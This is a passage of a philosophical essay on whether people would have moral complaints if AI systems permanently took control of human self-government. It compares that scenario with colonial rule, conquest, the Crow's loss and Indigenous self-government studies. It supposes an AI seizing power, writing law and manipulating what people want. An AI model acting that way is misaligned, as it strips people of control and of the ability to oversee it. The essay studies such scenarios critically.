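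Defenders of a claims-based view could say that nothing is left to object to once we have counted every Libyan's lost options, lost authorship and sense of subjection. This keeps the view simple, and it may leave out less than it seems to. Stilz herself traces the value of self-determination to individuals' interests as makers, and Maguire (2024), in *Self-Determination and the Value of Nationality*, traces it to a valuable relationship among people of the same nation. Maguire argues that this relationship gives them a claim to autonomy, so others should presumptively not interfere in their collective affairs. If claims like these belong to each person in the relationship, much of what seems collective about the loss may be something individuals lose together.

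Alternatively, the remainder could count as an impersonal reason, which does not depend on anybody's complaint. A policymaker might then prefer a future in which peoples govern themselves when the individual complaints on each side are about equal. But letting an impersonal reason outweigh a strong individual claim would give up the main idea of the view. And if the value of self-government counts although it belongs to nobody, defenders of the view also need to explain why the total value of a long and happy future does not count.

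The most radical response is to let groups hold claims of their own. Curran objected that adding up the passengers' delays would require inventing a person who suffers the total, since nobody does. A group claim avoids this objection only if the group itself can be wronged.

Some groups may themselves be subjects. In *Self-Determination and Moral Variation*, van der Vossen (2016) describes three people deciding whether markets alone should determine what everyone owns. They agree that markets should do so if the purpose of an economic system is to raise productivity and redistribution lowers productivity. The first person accepts only the claim about purpose, the second only the claim about redistribution, and the third both. A majority therefore accepts each claim, but only the third person accepts the conclusion. To be consistent, the group must adopt a view that most of its members reject.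 In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that groups with declared purposes must resolve such conflicts by reasoning as a group, and that groups that do this are subjects in their own right.

Humanity fails this test because it has no procedure for reaching a consistent view about anything. States more plausibly pass, although van der Vossen doubts that even they form moral views in this way. Even a group that can act may not be able to suffer a wrong. Lovett and Zuehl object that if a group has a will distinct from its members' wills, it is mysterious how the group's autonomy could benefit any of its members.

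The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* suggests that if law gives a group rights, violating them might wrong the group morally. But if groups had only the rights that law gave them, nobody could criticise a legal system for giving them none, even if AI systems had taken over and written the law.

Counting the remainder as a weak impersonal reason seems the most defensible of these responses. It fits the intuition that something is left over, and it doesn't require humanity to be a claimant.

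### People who never governed themselves

Humanity has never governed itself as one body, so perhaps nobody has a share in its self-government to lose. Bales's definition of disenfranchisement avoids this problem because it depends only on whether humans influence how civilisation develops. Even one dictator's whims would count as human influence, but a farmer who had no say in the dictator's decisions can hardly complain of losing that influence.

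It is also doubtful that all humans were ever entitled to govern together. One argument that they were relies on the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a right to take part in it. Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, finds problems with that principle and with proposals to redraw political boundaries based on it. If the principle is false, the fact that an AI's decisions affect 8 billion people doesn't show that they should have made those decisions jointly.

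However, a complaint depends on how the policymaker's options compare with one another, rather than with the past, so we have to ask what self-government each person would have had if the policymaker had chosen differently. For most people, that would be a say in the affairs of a town or a country. Suppose AI systems decided which planets to settle and which technologies to develop, but left every country in charge of its own schools, courts and taxes. Humanity would have lost most of its influence over civilisation's long-term course, but most citizens would have nearly as much self-government as before. Lovett and Zuehl remark that deciding Californian policy contributes more to Californians' autonomy than deciding Massachusetts's policy would. Control over distant planets presumably contributes even less. The individual complaint is therefore mainly about the loss of self-government in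 particular towns and countries, and only to a small extent about humanity's loss of control as a species.

How much a person loses depends on where she lives and what she does. A Norwegian who votes, argues and campaigns loses a good she has. Her neighbour who ignores politics already lacked it, according to Lovett and Zuehl, and loses only the option of having it. Many voters who do take part may lack it too. Lovett (2020) argues that if citizens are as ignorant, irrational and easily swayed as many people believe, they cannot have this part of democracy's value. But we can owe people the opportunity to govern themselves even if they would use it badly, just as parents owe their adult children the chance to make their own decisions.

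Someone living under a dictator has no such opportunity to lose. Lovett and Zuehl think that even a popular dictator's subjects author very little if they could not easily remove him. They may support what he does, but like the labourers who built the pyramids, they cannot coordinate on anything else, because he would punish anyone who tried to organise it.

A dictator's subject could lose the prospect of self-government. Mexicans voted out their ruling party in 2000, after 71 years. Human dictators also grow old, and their soldiers sometimes desert them, but a permanent AI government would have neither weakness. To use invented numbers, suppose that a lifetime of joint authorship is worth 10 points to a person, and that a dictator's subject has a 20 per cent chance of enjoying it for half her life. She would lose 1 point in expectation, while the Norwegian campaigner would lose close to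 10.

This has the uncomfortable result that people who already have no political freedom have the weakest complaint about permanently losing self-government. Voorhoeve's account somewhat reduces the difference between their complaint and other people's, because it gives more weight to the claims of people who are worse off. But someone who had lived in fear of a cruel dictator might gain far more from becoming a comfortable ward than she lost in political prospects, and would then have no complaint about the change overall.

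## Can people alive today complain about their descendants' future?

Someone who would gain from becoming a comfortable ward of AI might still object that her grandchildren could never be anything else. They may one day have complaints of their own, but she may have one now if their lack of freedom is a loss to her as well as to them. Her complaint could matter a great deal, because she is alive when the policymaker chooses and many of them are not. On a claims-based view, though, she can't just speak for them and has to show how the policy affects her.

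### Scheffler's two cases

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks us to imagine knowing that we will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after we die. Few of us would be indifferent just because we would already be dead. A cancer researcher already expects to die before anyone finds a cure, and she does her work anyway. But she would probably lose interest in it if she knew about the asteroid, since a cure might be decades away and would not help anyone for long. People would also see less point in having children, reforming institutions or writing books.

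In this doomsday case everyone's friends and children also die suddenly, which might explain the horror by itself. Scheffler therefore turns to a novel by P. D. James in which nobody has been born for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early, but humanity is about to end, and most people sink into apathy. Scheffler thinks real people would react in a similar way. They would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and stop caring about them. This is the "afterlife conjecture", where the afterlife means other people's survival after one's own death. But relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and friendship probably would too.

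Scheffler argues that the last generation would see a catastrophe even if robots kept them perfectly comfortable. This is his reply to a sceptic who might say they would be upset only because nobody would look after them in old age. His claim seems right, but it is a judgement about an imaginary case, supported by a novel, and nobody can test it.

### Is it enough that people survive?

Wards would still have children, so wardship would deprive us of nothing if we needed only the survival of human beings. Scheffler thinks most of us also hope that later generations will share our most important values, although human survival matters to us apart from this hope, and we accept that values will change in ways we would not welcome. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler (2018) adds that we want the generations to continue "under conditions conducive to human flourishing". A comfortable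 ward's life may or may not meet that condition, depending on whether flourishing requires control over one's own affairs.

Some projects that extinction would ruin could survive wardship. A cure for cancer would still save people, and an AI might find it sooner. A novelist would still have readers. Choirs and religions could continue. People could still hope that their families will remember them, and Scheffler thinks this matters to people because it makes the future seem less like a gathering of strangers.

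The projects that fail are those that need successors with power. A woman might spend her life campaigning for a written constitution, expecting later citizens to defend and improve it. Wards could study and admire her constitution, but they could not govern themselves by it. Scheffler describes people in a tradition as custodians of values they pass on, and nobody can pass on the practice of self-government to people who cannot govern. So it seems that most living people would lose far less if their descendants became wards than if they had no descendants at all, while a few, like the campaigner, would lose nearly as much. Scheffler does not discuss wards, and this comparison is an inference from the examples.

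Some philosophers think humanity itself can end while people live on. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns discusses Johann Frick's case in which each generation starts from scratch, unaware that any earlier one existed. Frick thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" would then be lost. Finneron-Burns adds cases in which a virus destroys people's ability to reason, people become so dependent on technology that they lose their intelligence, or everyone lives wretchedly under a totalitarian world government. Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing.

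By that definition, humanity would have ended if people everywhere led wretched lives under AI control. It would survive if they lived comfortably and their dependence on AI left their minds intact, because the definition does not mention self-government. Nick Bostrom instead defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include the AI. On his definition, humanity might have a splendid future in which human beings played no part. Finneron-Burns rejects this, and suggests that it may matter to us that humans are the ones who think and create, because we feel kinship with them.

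### Personal complaints and impersonal reasons

Even if living people care about their descendants' future, they may not have a complaint. They might care about it as they care about the survival of tigers, without being any worse off if it goes badly.

Scheffler's 2018 book offers four kinds of reason for concern about later generations, which Hilary Greaves's review calls reasons of interest, love, valuation and reciprocity. Reasons of interest look most like a personal complaint, because they rest on the idea that much of what we do has more value if people survive us. But Greaves thinks it would be "somewhat grotesque" to give much weight to how I feel about my own life when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. Scheffler rejects this self-interested reading and says that our interest in future people's survival is not the only reason they matter to us. Greaves replies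 that reasons of interest then add nothing to the other reasons for caring about future people.

A claims-based view needs the reading that Scheffler rejects, since a complaint has to be about a loss to the person making it. That reading would be grotesque as a full account of why future people matter, but not as an account of what one living person loses. A widow can mention her own loneliness without implying that it was the worst thing about her husband's death. The more serious difficulty is that people alive today may not be worse off at all. Greaves doubts that needing to be needed by posterity is a healthy attitude, and someone who took up other worthwhile projects might have a life just as good as before. That person would have reason to mourn the future they had hoped for, but not much of a complaint.

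In *Why Care About the Future?*, Partridge (1981) had earlier made the stronger claim that people have a basic need for "self-transcendence", which means being part of something other than oneself, helping it and wanting it to last. He imagines astronomers discovering that the sun will explode in two hundred years. Most of us would find this dreadful, though it would kill nobody we will ever love, and Partridge explains the reaction by this need. Partridge thinks people who lack such concerns deserve pity because their lives are poorer.

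Partridge thinks people need to care about the future, but a person can do that whatever happens after her death, so this need gives her less of a personal stake than it seems to. Someone who dies devoted to a republic that an AI will soon abolish has already had the benefit of her devotion. Partridge also contrasts the miser, who wants his money to be safe for his own sake, with the artist, who wants her work to endure for the work's own sake. If the artist's concern is that selfless, her objection to the work's destruction is not about herself. Partridge's account therefore gives people a personal complaint mainly where a policy makes it impossible to care about the future, for example because everyone can see that there will soon be nothing left to contribute to.

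Janna Thompson's account supports a complaint more directly. *Janna Thompson's "Identity and Obligation in a Transgenerational Polity"*, from God and the Good Life, identifies the lifetime-transcending interest as a key concept in her work. This is an interest in how things go beyond one's own life, such as a wish that one's children will prosper or that one's country will keep its promises. The interest belongs to the person who has it, so she can complain of a policy that defeats it. Many of these wishes can be fulfilled only if later generations have power of their own. For example, a country under an AI's control cannot keep a promise to protect a forest if the AI has decided to build there.

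Frick's reason, by contrast, is impersonal. *On the survival of humanity* (2017) compares two reasons for humanity to survive. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other, which Frick defends, is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not only for what it does for anyone. That gives us reason to want humanity to flourish as well as continue, and perhaps to remain free. But it gives no particular person a complaint, so on a claims-based view it could at most break a tie.

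Handfield thinks the main reasons to prolong the species come from the particular attachments and projects of its last few generations, and that impartial reasons will probably end up favouring extinction. If that is right, the personal complaint may be stronger than the impersonal case.

### When nobody dies out

In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, it would end rational life and civilisation, existing people might suffer pain or death, and they might suffer psychological trauma. Finneron-Burns argues that contractualists can accept only the last two, which concern existing people. This resembles what Torres, in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), calls an equivalence view, on which extinction is bad only because of how it comes about.

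If AI makes everyone a comfortable ward, nobody need suffer pain or death, so only trauma remains of the two reasons to complain. A government could then avoid the complaint by making the change too gradual to notice or by lying about it. This conclusion is hard to accept, but contractualists can avoid it if they allow people to object to things other than suffering, such as the defeat of their life's work.

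Disempowerment also differs from extinction because it leaves billions of later people who could complain for themselves. The non-identity problem makes their complaints hard to state. A policy that changes the whole economy changes who meets whom and when they conceive children, so after a few generations nobody alive would have existed under the alternative policy. A ward born in 2150 with a pleasant life cannot say that she would have been better off if humans had kept control, because she would never have been born. Curran avoids the problem by assuming that future people can complain about their well-being just as we can. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, use Derek Parfit's suggestion that existing can be good for someone without being better for her than never existing, and argue that future people may even have claims to be born. But a claim to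 be born does not help the ward, who already exists. Domination or inferior standing gives her a better complaint, because neither requires her to be worse off than she would otherwise have been.

Her grandmother, who is alive when the policymaker chooses, does not have this problem, because she exists whichever policy the government adopts.

### Harm after death

The grandmother may well die before the change is complete. Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, because once we are dead there is nobody left for it to harm. If he was right, it is hard to see how anything that happens after we die could harm us.

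Events after a person's death can determine whether their life's work succeeded. Suppose an engineer dies while others are finishing her dam, and a year later it collapses because a contractor used bad concrete. Her project failed, although the collapse changed nothing she did or felt. If achievement is good for people, her life contained less of that good than if the dam had stood. A desire theorist can likewise say she did not get what she wanted. A hedonist must deny that the collapse harmed her.

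Not every unfulfilled wish is a harm, though. Parfit imagines someone who meets a stranger with a serious disease, hopes that he recovers and never hears of him again. If he does recover, it is implausible that this makes her life go better. Events after a person's death seem to affect how well her life went only when they concern something central to it, such as her children or her life's work. A vague hope that humanity will be free in a thousand years is more like the hope about the stranger.

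The same reasoning applies to a parent who dies believing that her children will help to govern their country, when an AI has already made this impossible. Scheffler imagines an all-powerful being that could restore our sense that things matter either by giving humanity a future or by giving us a drug that makes us believe it has one. We would not think these equally good, which suggests that we take the value of our activities to depend on what will really happen. But Scheffler concedes that we might be wrong about this, because the afterlife conjecture directly supports only a claim about our attitudes, and a deceived parent's attitudes are unchanged. If success matters as well as the belief in it, she still has a complaint, but it is weaker than that of a parent who knows, because she has been spared the grief.

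### Whose complaint is it?

A parent can complain of her own grief, the change in her relationship with her child, and the failure of her effort to bring up someone who could run her own life. She may also object that her child's life will be worse, but that complaint belongs to the child, and treating it as the parent's too would count the same loss twice. This mistake would rarely matter on a strict pairwise view, because nobody adds the two complaints together. It matters more if we allow some adding, since a child with four devoted grandparents would then seem to have a better case for protection than an orphan.

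Another worry is that the parent is trying to control her descendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* points out that living people already have a kind of power over later generations that those generations can never have over them. A man who wants his grandchildren to stay in his church has no serious complaint if they leave. If later generations would be happy as wards, whether their ancestors' wishes should count depends on what the ancestors want. Grandchildren are entitled to disappoint a wish that they vote or hold office, because it is a wish about how they live. But a wish that they be able to choose how they live leaves the decision to them, and permanent disempowerment defeats that wish even if they are content.

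People without children can have this complaint too. Scheffler deliberately avoids making children central, and in the infertility case there are no future individuals for anyone to love. The childless campaigner for a constitution has more to complain of than a father who takes little interest in his sons. Someone who lives mainly for comfort and pleasure may have almost nothing to complain of, since Scheffler thinks doomsday would affect those pursuits least.

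### Near and distant descendants

The complaint is strongest for someone like a mother whose children are four and six when the change begins. The children exist whatever the policymaker does, she will probably live to see what happens to them, and bringing them up is one of the main projects of her life. If they become controlled subjects, her fear for them could spoil the rest of her life. If they become comfortable wards, she still has a serious complaint, but it is much weaker than a bereaved parent's, because her children are alive, well and able to love her. It is also likely to be weaker than her children's own complaint, since they lose control of their lives, while her loss is of a hope she had for them.

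Scheffler would rather die sooner, with humanity surviving, than live longer as the last person on earth. This suggests other people's survival can matter enormously to us. But his choice also spares him years of total solitude, and he would get most of what he is choosing even if the survivors were wards of AI, so we can infer little from it about how much he values their freedom.

The complaint is weak for someone who cares only about distant generations. In the film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away. Scheffler thinks we need humanity to survive in good health for an indefinitely long time after us, but not forever. If people kept control for another five hundred years and then lost it, hardly anything a person does today would be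 worth less to her. She might think the outcome terrible, and might be right, but she would be objecting on behalf of other people.

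## What do conquest and colonial rule show about lost sovereignty?

Conquest and colonial rule are the nearest real examples of permanent disempowerment. Many peoples, including the Crow of the American West, the Māori of New Zealand and the Algerians, survived while outsiders took over the power to decide how they would live.

Colonial rule is hard to compare with rule by AI because colonial rulers usually did much worse things than take power. In the Congo Free State, which King Leopold of Belgium ran as his private property, officials held families hostage until the men brought in their quota of rubber. Stilz notes that up to half the inhabitants had died by the time Leopold's rule ended. These wrongs are obvious, and they have little in common with living comfortably under an AI's guardianship. Several philosophers have therefore asked whether colonial rule would still have been wrong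 without the killing and theft.

### The benevolent coloniser

Ypi (2013), in *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, argues that colonialism wrongs people by forcing them into a political association that denies them equal and reciprocal terms, either when it is formed or in its later rules. On this account, a colonial power that raised living standards and governed fairly would still have wronged people by imposing its rule without their agreement. Ypi compares this to forced marriage. Suppose a woman's parents make her marry a man who drinks and bullies her. They later regret it, end the marriage, and make her marry someone richer and more charming. She is better off with her second husband, but she had no say in choosing him either.

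The agreement also has to be genuine. Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Britain in 1840. They gave up sovereignty in the English text but kept the full exercise of their chieftainship in the Māori text. A town that signed a contract handing its services to an AI company on terms it did not understand might have a similar complaint.

Ypi thinks the wrong of colonial rule can end without independence. People in Guadeloupe and Martinique, once French colonies, are now French citizens with full political rights and seats in both houses of parliament, so on Ypi's account they no longer suffer this injustice. The complaint of comfortable wards of AI could not end this way, because their votes would never change anything. But Ypi deliberately does not compare the seriousness of this wrong with that of other kinds of oppression, so we can't tell from the account how strong the wards'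 complaint would be.

Valentini (2015), in *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism*, objects that Ypi never settles whom colonialism wrongs. Suppose Sweden peacefully took over Canada, governed it justly and let Canadians vote on equal terms. If the takeover wrongs each Canadian because she did not consent, then nearly every government wrongs its citizens, since hardly anyone has consented to the state they live in. If it wrongs Canada as a group with a will of its own, then a better state would also wrong a tyrannical one by taking it over, even if the tyrant's subjects welcomed it. Valentini rejects that result because she thinks a group's moral standing should depend on how well it serves the legitimate interests of individuals.

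Valentini suggests that the Swedish takeover might not be wrong at all, and might only seem wrong because real takeovers are nearly always violent and we have learned to condemn them all. Alternatively, she suggests, each Canadian might lose something. A Canadian might lose institutions she could see as partly her own creation, which is Stilz's idea, or she might be disrespected, as people in a British queue are when someone pushes in front of them. A claims-based view can count either loss, because each belongs to a particular person.

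However, Valentini thinks people have these complaints only if their society was reasonably just before the takeover, and that a takeover that replaced injustice with justice would not be wrong. So if rule by an AI could be just, people who now live under a cruel dictator could not object on these grounds to an AI replacing him. But it is doubtful that rule by an AI could be just, because Valentini also thinks governments wrong people by denying them equal status, and the AI's wards would be equal only in having no political power.

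Stilz's objection to the imagined annexation of Libya applies to real colonies too. Ireland elected members of the British Parliament from 1801 until its independence in 1922, and France gave all adult Algerians the vote in the 1950s, yet popular movements in both countries still demanded independence. Stilz compares them to a woman whose alcoholic husband has become sober and loving, but who can reasonably no longer value the marriage. Such alienation sometimes fades. American plantation owners overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893, but 93 per cent of voters later supported statehood, and Stilz concludes that any reason to restore Hawaii's independence had lapsed. But Native Hawaiians were a minority of the population by then, so the vote may not show how they felt.

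Stilz also gives a rough idea of how serious the complaint is. If a group's only grievance is that it feels alienated from a state that treats it justly and lets it vote, Stilz thinks its claim to redraw the borders can justify "at least moderate costs" to others. Most people would describe a claim to be saved from death in stronger terms. Wards would have a stronger claim than the alienated group because they would have no effective vote, but their position would still be much closer to that group's than to that of Leopold's subjects.

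### Who is the author of a people's decisions?

*Why Colonialism is Wrong* (Renzo, 2019) gives a different account of the loss, in which a political community governs itself when its members act together through their institutions and its decisions come from them alone. Annexing a country is like putting someone in a coma, because the community can no longer act as a group. Colonising it is more like hypnosis, because its members still obey laws, pay taxes and cooperate with officials, but another power controls what the community decides. On Renzo's account, colonising a country would be wrong even if it made everybody richer, because the coloniser would still control the community's decisions.

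Renzo thinks the community's loss is entirely a loss to its members. If outsiders stop a couple from deciding together how to bring up their children, they wrong both parents, even if one of them prefers the outsiders' plan. But on this view, a person suffers this wrong only if she is committed to making decisions with her fellow citizens. If another country colonised France, a French citizen without that commitment would not be wronged in this way, although she might suffer in many other ways.

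Renzo's distinction between hypnosis and pressure helps show when gradual disempowerment takes away self-government. Someone who opens her employer's safe because a robber threatens her children still makes her own decision. Similarly, a government that adopts AI for fear of falling behind its rivals is still governing. It stops governing once AI systems determine its policies and no official can overrule them. Renzo does not discuss AI, but the argument seems to apply to it.

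People can also lose authorship of their political choices while keeping a vote. In the late nineteenth century, France gave full citizenship to people in its African colonies who converted to Christianity and adopted French values and customs. Renzo argues that these citizens' political choices did not express their own will, because the colonisers had manipulated it. An AI could similarly let the people it rules vote after shaping what they want.

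*The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism* (Agrawal and Buchanan, 2025) argues that the basic wrong was that colonisers regarded the colonised as unable to manage their own affairs, like children or mentally incompetent adults. That belief was false. An AI might have better grounds for thinking that it could govern people more competently than they govern themselves. But people can be less competent than an AI and still be capable of governing themselves. A woman is entitled to invest her own savings even if her bank would invest them better.

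Philosophers have not settled this debate. *On Relational Injustice* argues that colonialism was wrong even if it brought colonised peoples more benefit than harm. Moore (2016) surveys the main views: some philosophers think colonialism was unjust only because of what colonisers happened to do, while others find one, two or three injustices in colonialism itself. Most of these writers think something about colonialism would be wrong even without the violence. They rely largely on our reactions to imaginary cases like the Swedish takeover, which are better evidence of whether people have a complaint than of how strong it is. To judge its strength, we need to know what losing control did to people's lives.

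### Social death

In *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), the sociologist Orlando Patterson argued that slaves suffered a kind of death while still alive, because slavery cut them off from their families and ancestors. An owner could sell a child away from its mother, and neither had any recognised claim to the other.

In *Genocide and Social Death*, Card (2003) argues that genocide differs from other mass murder because it destroys a people's social vitality, meaning the relationships within and between generations that give their lives identity and meaning. This can happen without killing, for example when a state takes a people's children and raises them in another culture. A claims-based view can count this harm because individuals suffer it, even though they suffer it because they belong to the group.

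Card says it is "not obvious" that physical death is worse than social death. The comparison is reasonable for a woman whose children the state has taken, whose religion is illegal and whose language nobody around her speaks. But she might still make friends, learn another language or find her children again, which she could not do if she were dead. Social death was seldom complete even under slavery, since enslaved people formed families, churches and communities even though their owners could break them up.

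Wardship would destroy much less. According to a talk published by PBS Wisconsin, social vitality depends on friends and family and on linguistic, educational, political, economic, artistic and religious institutions. Comfortable wards would lose most of what matters in political institutions and some of what matters in economic ones, but they could keep the rest. Controlled subjects, who cannot travel or organise freely, would lose considerably more. Calling comfortable wardship social death would be an exaggeration, unless people's other relationships turned out to depend on running a society together.

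### When a way of life loses its point

The Crow kept their families and many of their customs but lost the activities around which they had organised their lives. Near the end of the nineteenth century, Americans pressed them to give up hunting and move to a reservation, as Charles Taylor explains in a 2007 review in The New York Review of Books. *Radical Hope* (Lear, 2006) starts from something that Plenty Coups, their last great chief, said near the end of his life. He said that his people lost heart when the buffalo went away, and that "after this nothing happened".

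Plenty Coups did go on to farm and to defend Crow land in Washington, but Lear suggests that nothing could any longer count as an event of the kind that had made up a Crow life. A Crow warrior won honour by "counting coup", for instance by striking an armed enemy in battle and getting away. After the fighting between tribes ended, a man could still make the same gesture with a stick, but it would not be counting coup. He could no longer succeed at what he cared about, or even fail at it.

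*Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope* contrasts this with ordinary defeat. When Sparta defeated Athens after nearly thirty years of war, an oligarchy replaced the democracy. The Athenians had lost a practice they cherished, but they still understood what it would be to govern themselves and how to try to regain it.

Disempowerment by AI would probably resemble the Crow's loss where politics is concerned and be much milder in the rest of life. If votes changed nothing, a woman could give speeches and win a seat on a council, but she would not be governing, just as the man with the stick would not be counting coup. A lifelong campaigner might feel that nothing had happened since AI took control. Her neighbour who lived for his garden and his grandchildren would hardly notice a difference. So the loss could be nearly as bad as death for a few people whose lives had a single purpose, but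 not for most wards. Lear writes about the Crow, so applying his account to AI is an inference.

Even the Crow did not lose everything worth having. They are still a people, and Lear credits Plenty Coups with "radical hope", the hope that a good way to live would emerge even though nobody could yet describe it. If he had been killed, he would have had nothing to hope for in his own life.

### Self-government and suicide in British Columbia

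Plenty Coups found a way to go on living, but others in similar circumstances did not. *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (Chandler and Lalonde, 1998) compared youth suicide rates in 196 bands, or local Indigenous communities, in British Columbia. In some bands the rate was 800 times the national average. According to *Trends in Adolescent Suicide by Method in the US, 1999-2020*, more than half of the bands had had no youth suicides in about five years.

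Chandler and Lalonde used data from 1987 to 1992 to examine six signs that a band was preserving its culture and controlling its own affairs. These concerned claims to its land, self-government, education, health care, police and fire services, and buildings for cultural activities. Each was associated with a lower suicide rate, and bands with more of them tended to have lower rates.

Their explanation is that people take care of their future only if they see it as their own. Teenagers change so quickly that they can lose the sense of being one continuous person, and this sense is harder to regain in a culture that is in disarray. In related research, 84 per cent of about 50 suicidal adolescents could find no reason to regard themselves as the same person over time, while psychiatric patients of a similar age who were not suicidal always could. But despair might have caused this loss of continuity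 rather than resulted from it.

Chandler and Lalonde found the same pattern in data from 1993 to 2000. They also added local control of child welfare services and a band council made up mostly of women to their list of signs, according to a summary by Ɂehdzo Got'ı̨nę Gots'ę́ Nákedı, the Sahtú Renewable Resources Board.

*Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations* points out that the signs may measure local autonomy or self-determination as well as culture. A band that runs its own fire service, for example, has more control over its affairs but is not necessarily more traditional. This makes the results more relevant to lost self-government, but it also makes the effects of self-government and culture hard to separate.

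The results also do not establish that either one prevents suicide. *The RISC research project*, a later study of injuries in the same province, describes the original finding as "not causal". A band with more money, less trauma or better leaders might be more likely to win control of its schools and might also lose fewer young people to suicide.

Small populations also exaggerate the differences between bands. Suppose each band has 50 young people and a true suicide rate of 100 per 100,000 a year. We would expect 0.25 deaths per band over five years, so about 78 per cent of the bands would have none. A band with one death would appear to have a rate of 400 per 100,000, although its true rate was the same as the others'. Chance alone is less likely to explain the link with self-government and culture, because that link appeared in both periods.

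Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Trends in Adolescent Suicide by Method in the US, 1999-2020* also reports that a monitoring system set up by the White Mountain Apache Tribe in Arizona reduced suicide attempts and deaths among adolescents between 2001 and 2014. But that programme was aimed directly at suicide, so its results don't show what self-government does by itself. In Australia, *Protective Factors against Self-Harm and Suicidality among Australian Indigenous Adolescents* found no protective effect from how much parents thought their children valued their cultural identity. But this measures a family's attitudes, and a community's control over its institutions may matter in a different way.

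The British Columbia studies are some evidence that losing control of local institutions contributes to some young people's suicides. If it does, the loss can sometimes be as serious for a person as any loss could be. But most young people in bands with little control of their own affairs did not die by suicide, so we can't infer that a typical person finds such a life not worth living. The studies also compare communities within Canada, none of which was a sovereign state, so they provide little evidence about humanity losing control over civilisation as a whole.

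### Putting a price on cultural loss

An Australian court has tried to put a monetary value on a related kind of loss. Between 1980 and 1996, the Northern Territory's government granted land and built public works in the remote town of Timber Creek. The University of Melbourne's *Northern Territory v Griffiths (Deceased) and Jones* counts 53 such acts, which damaged or ended the native title of the Ngaliwurru and Nungali peoples. Native title means rights in land that Australian law recognises because they come from Indigenous law and custom. According to Go To Court, the native title area was only 1.26 square kilometres.

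In *Northern Territory v Griffiths*, the High Court of Australia (2019) awarded the native title claimants half the land's freehold value, with interest, for economic loss and A$1.3 million for cultural loss. The trial judge had set the economic loss at 80 per cent of freehold value, and the first appeal court had set it at 65 per cent. HopgoodGanim's *Australia's first High Court determination of compensation for native title* (2019) reports that the total fell from A$3,300,661 at trial to A$2,899,446 on the first appeal and A$2,530,350 in the High Court. The High Court left the trial judge's figure for cultural loss unchanged, so that figure made up just over half of the final award.

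So the judges accepted that harm to people's relationship with land can be a loss beyond the land's market price, and that this loss can be worth more than the land rights themselves. But the court awarded the money to the group without working out what any one member had lost, and it did not put a value on sovereignty. Australian courts do not hear challenges to the Crown's original acquisition of sovereignty, so the claim could concern only what later governments did to particular pieces of land.

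It is also unclear how much we can learn from the size of the award. Nicholls and Nolan (2019), in *Calculating Cultural Loss and Compensation in Native Title*, stress how badly Western ideas of ownership fit the non-economic relationship that many Indigenous Australians have with land. A court that finds a loss has to name some figure, even if no amount of money could make up for the loss. Courts also award damages when someone dies through someone else's negligence, and we don't take the sum to be what the victim's life was worth to them.

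### How AI rule would differ

The most important difference between colonized peoples and comfortable wards is that colonial rulers took much more than power. The Crow lost most of their land as well as the hunt, and Canada sent Indigenous children to residential schools that separated them from their families and languages. We can't tell how much of the later suffering came from the loss of self-government alone, so colonial history probably makes wardship look worse than it would be. It is a better guide to the lives of controlled subjects and marginal survivors, whom AI-run firms might drive off their land.

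Colonial rule is also a weaker comparison because the rulers were human, and much of what people resented was the contempt of one group of humans for another. An AI might feel no contempt, and if it ruled everyone alike, it would not single out any people as unfit to govern themselves. This difference does not weaken the comparison where a few humans rule through AI.

In other ways, human rulers were easier to live under than an AI might be. Campaigners could appeal to their consciences, as the British Anti-Slavery and Aborigines Protection Society did when it pressed for an end to forced labour. Colonial governments also needed local workers, taxpayers and officials, which gave colonised peoples some bargaining power that humans would not have against a very capable AI.

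Permanence makes AI disempowerment worse. An Indian or Algerian in 1930 could hope that her children would live in an independent country, and she would have been right. Stilz accepts that foreigners can legitimately rule for a time over a people that cannot yet protect its members' basic rights, but only if they aim to make that people independent as soon as possible. Permanent rule by an AI could not meet that condition, however well the AI governed.

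Colonised peoples could also appeal to others for help. After the First World War, the League of Nations set up a commission that demanded annual reports on some colonial territories and publicised abuses. Former colonial administrators often sat on it, so it was hardly impartial, but it put some outside pressure on the rulers. The Ngaliwurru and Nungali peoples could sue a government in a court that the government obeyed. If AI systems controlled every country, people would have no foreign ally, no independent court and nowhere to go into exile. They would also have no self-governing society left to learn from, so those who wanted to run their own affairs after two centuries of AI rule might have to learn how from books.

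## Is it permissible to kill to prevent a bloodless conquest?

Some colonised peoples fought for their independence. If it can be right to kill for self-government, then self-government must have some weight against life. Philosophers of war test this idea with an imaginary case, the bloodless conquest, in which invaders end a people's self-government but kill only those who resist. People under such a conqueror would be in much the same position as people whom AI had disempowered without killing.

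In *What Rights May Be Defended by Means of War?*, McMahan takes an example from John Steinbeck's novel *The Moon Is Down*. An army occupies a mining town, and its colonel tells the mayor that he only wants the coal, with as little friction as possible. When an officer orders a miner to work, the miner attacks him and kills a second officer who steps in. The occupiers execute the miner, and Steinbeck presents him as a hero. McMahan calls such an invasion "lesser aggression", because the invaders use violence only as a means and would rather not need it.

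### Rodin's problem

The philosopher David Rodin doubts that the miner's side may kill. In *The Myth of National Self-Defence*, he begins with the chocolate company Cadbury, which a Quaker founded in 1824 and which later built a model village for its workers. Cadbury stayed independent until Kraft took it over in 2010. Many people feared it would lose its distinctive character, but nobody suggested defending it with guns. Rodin asks why a state may kill to stay independent if a community like Cadbury may not.

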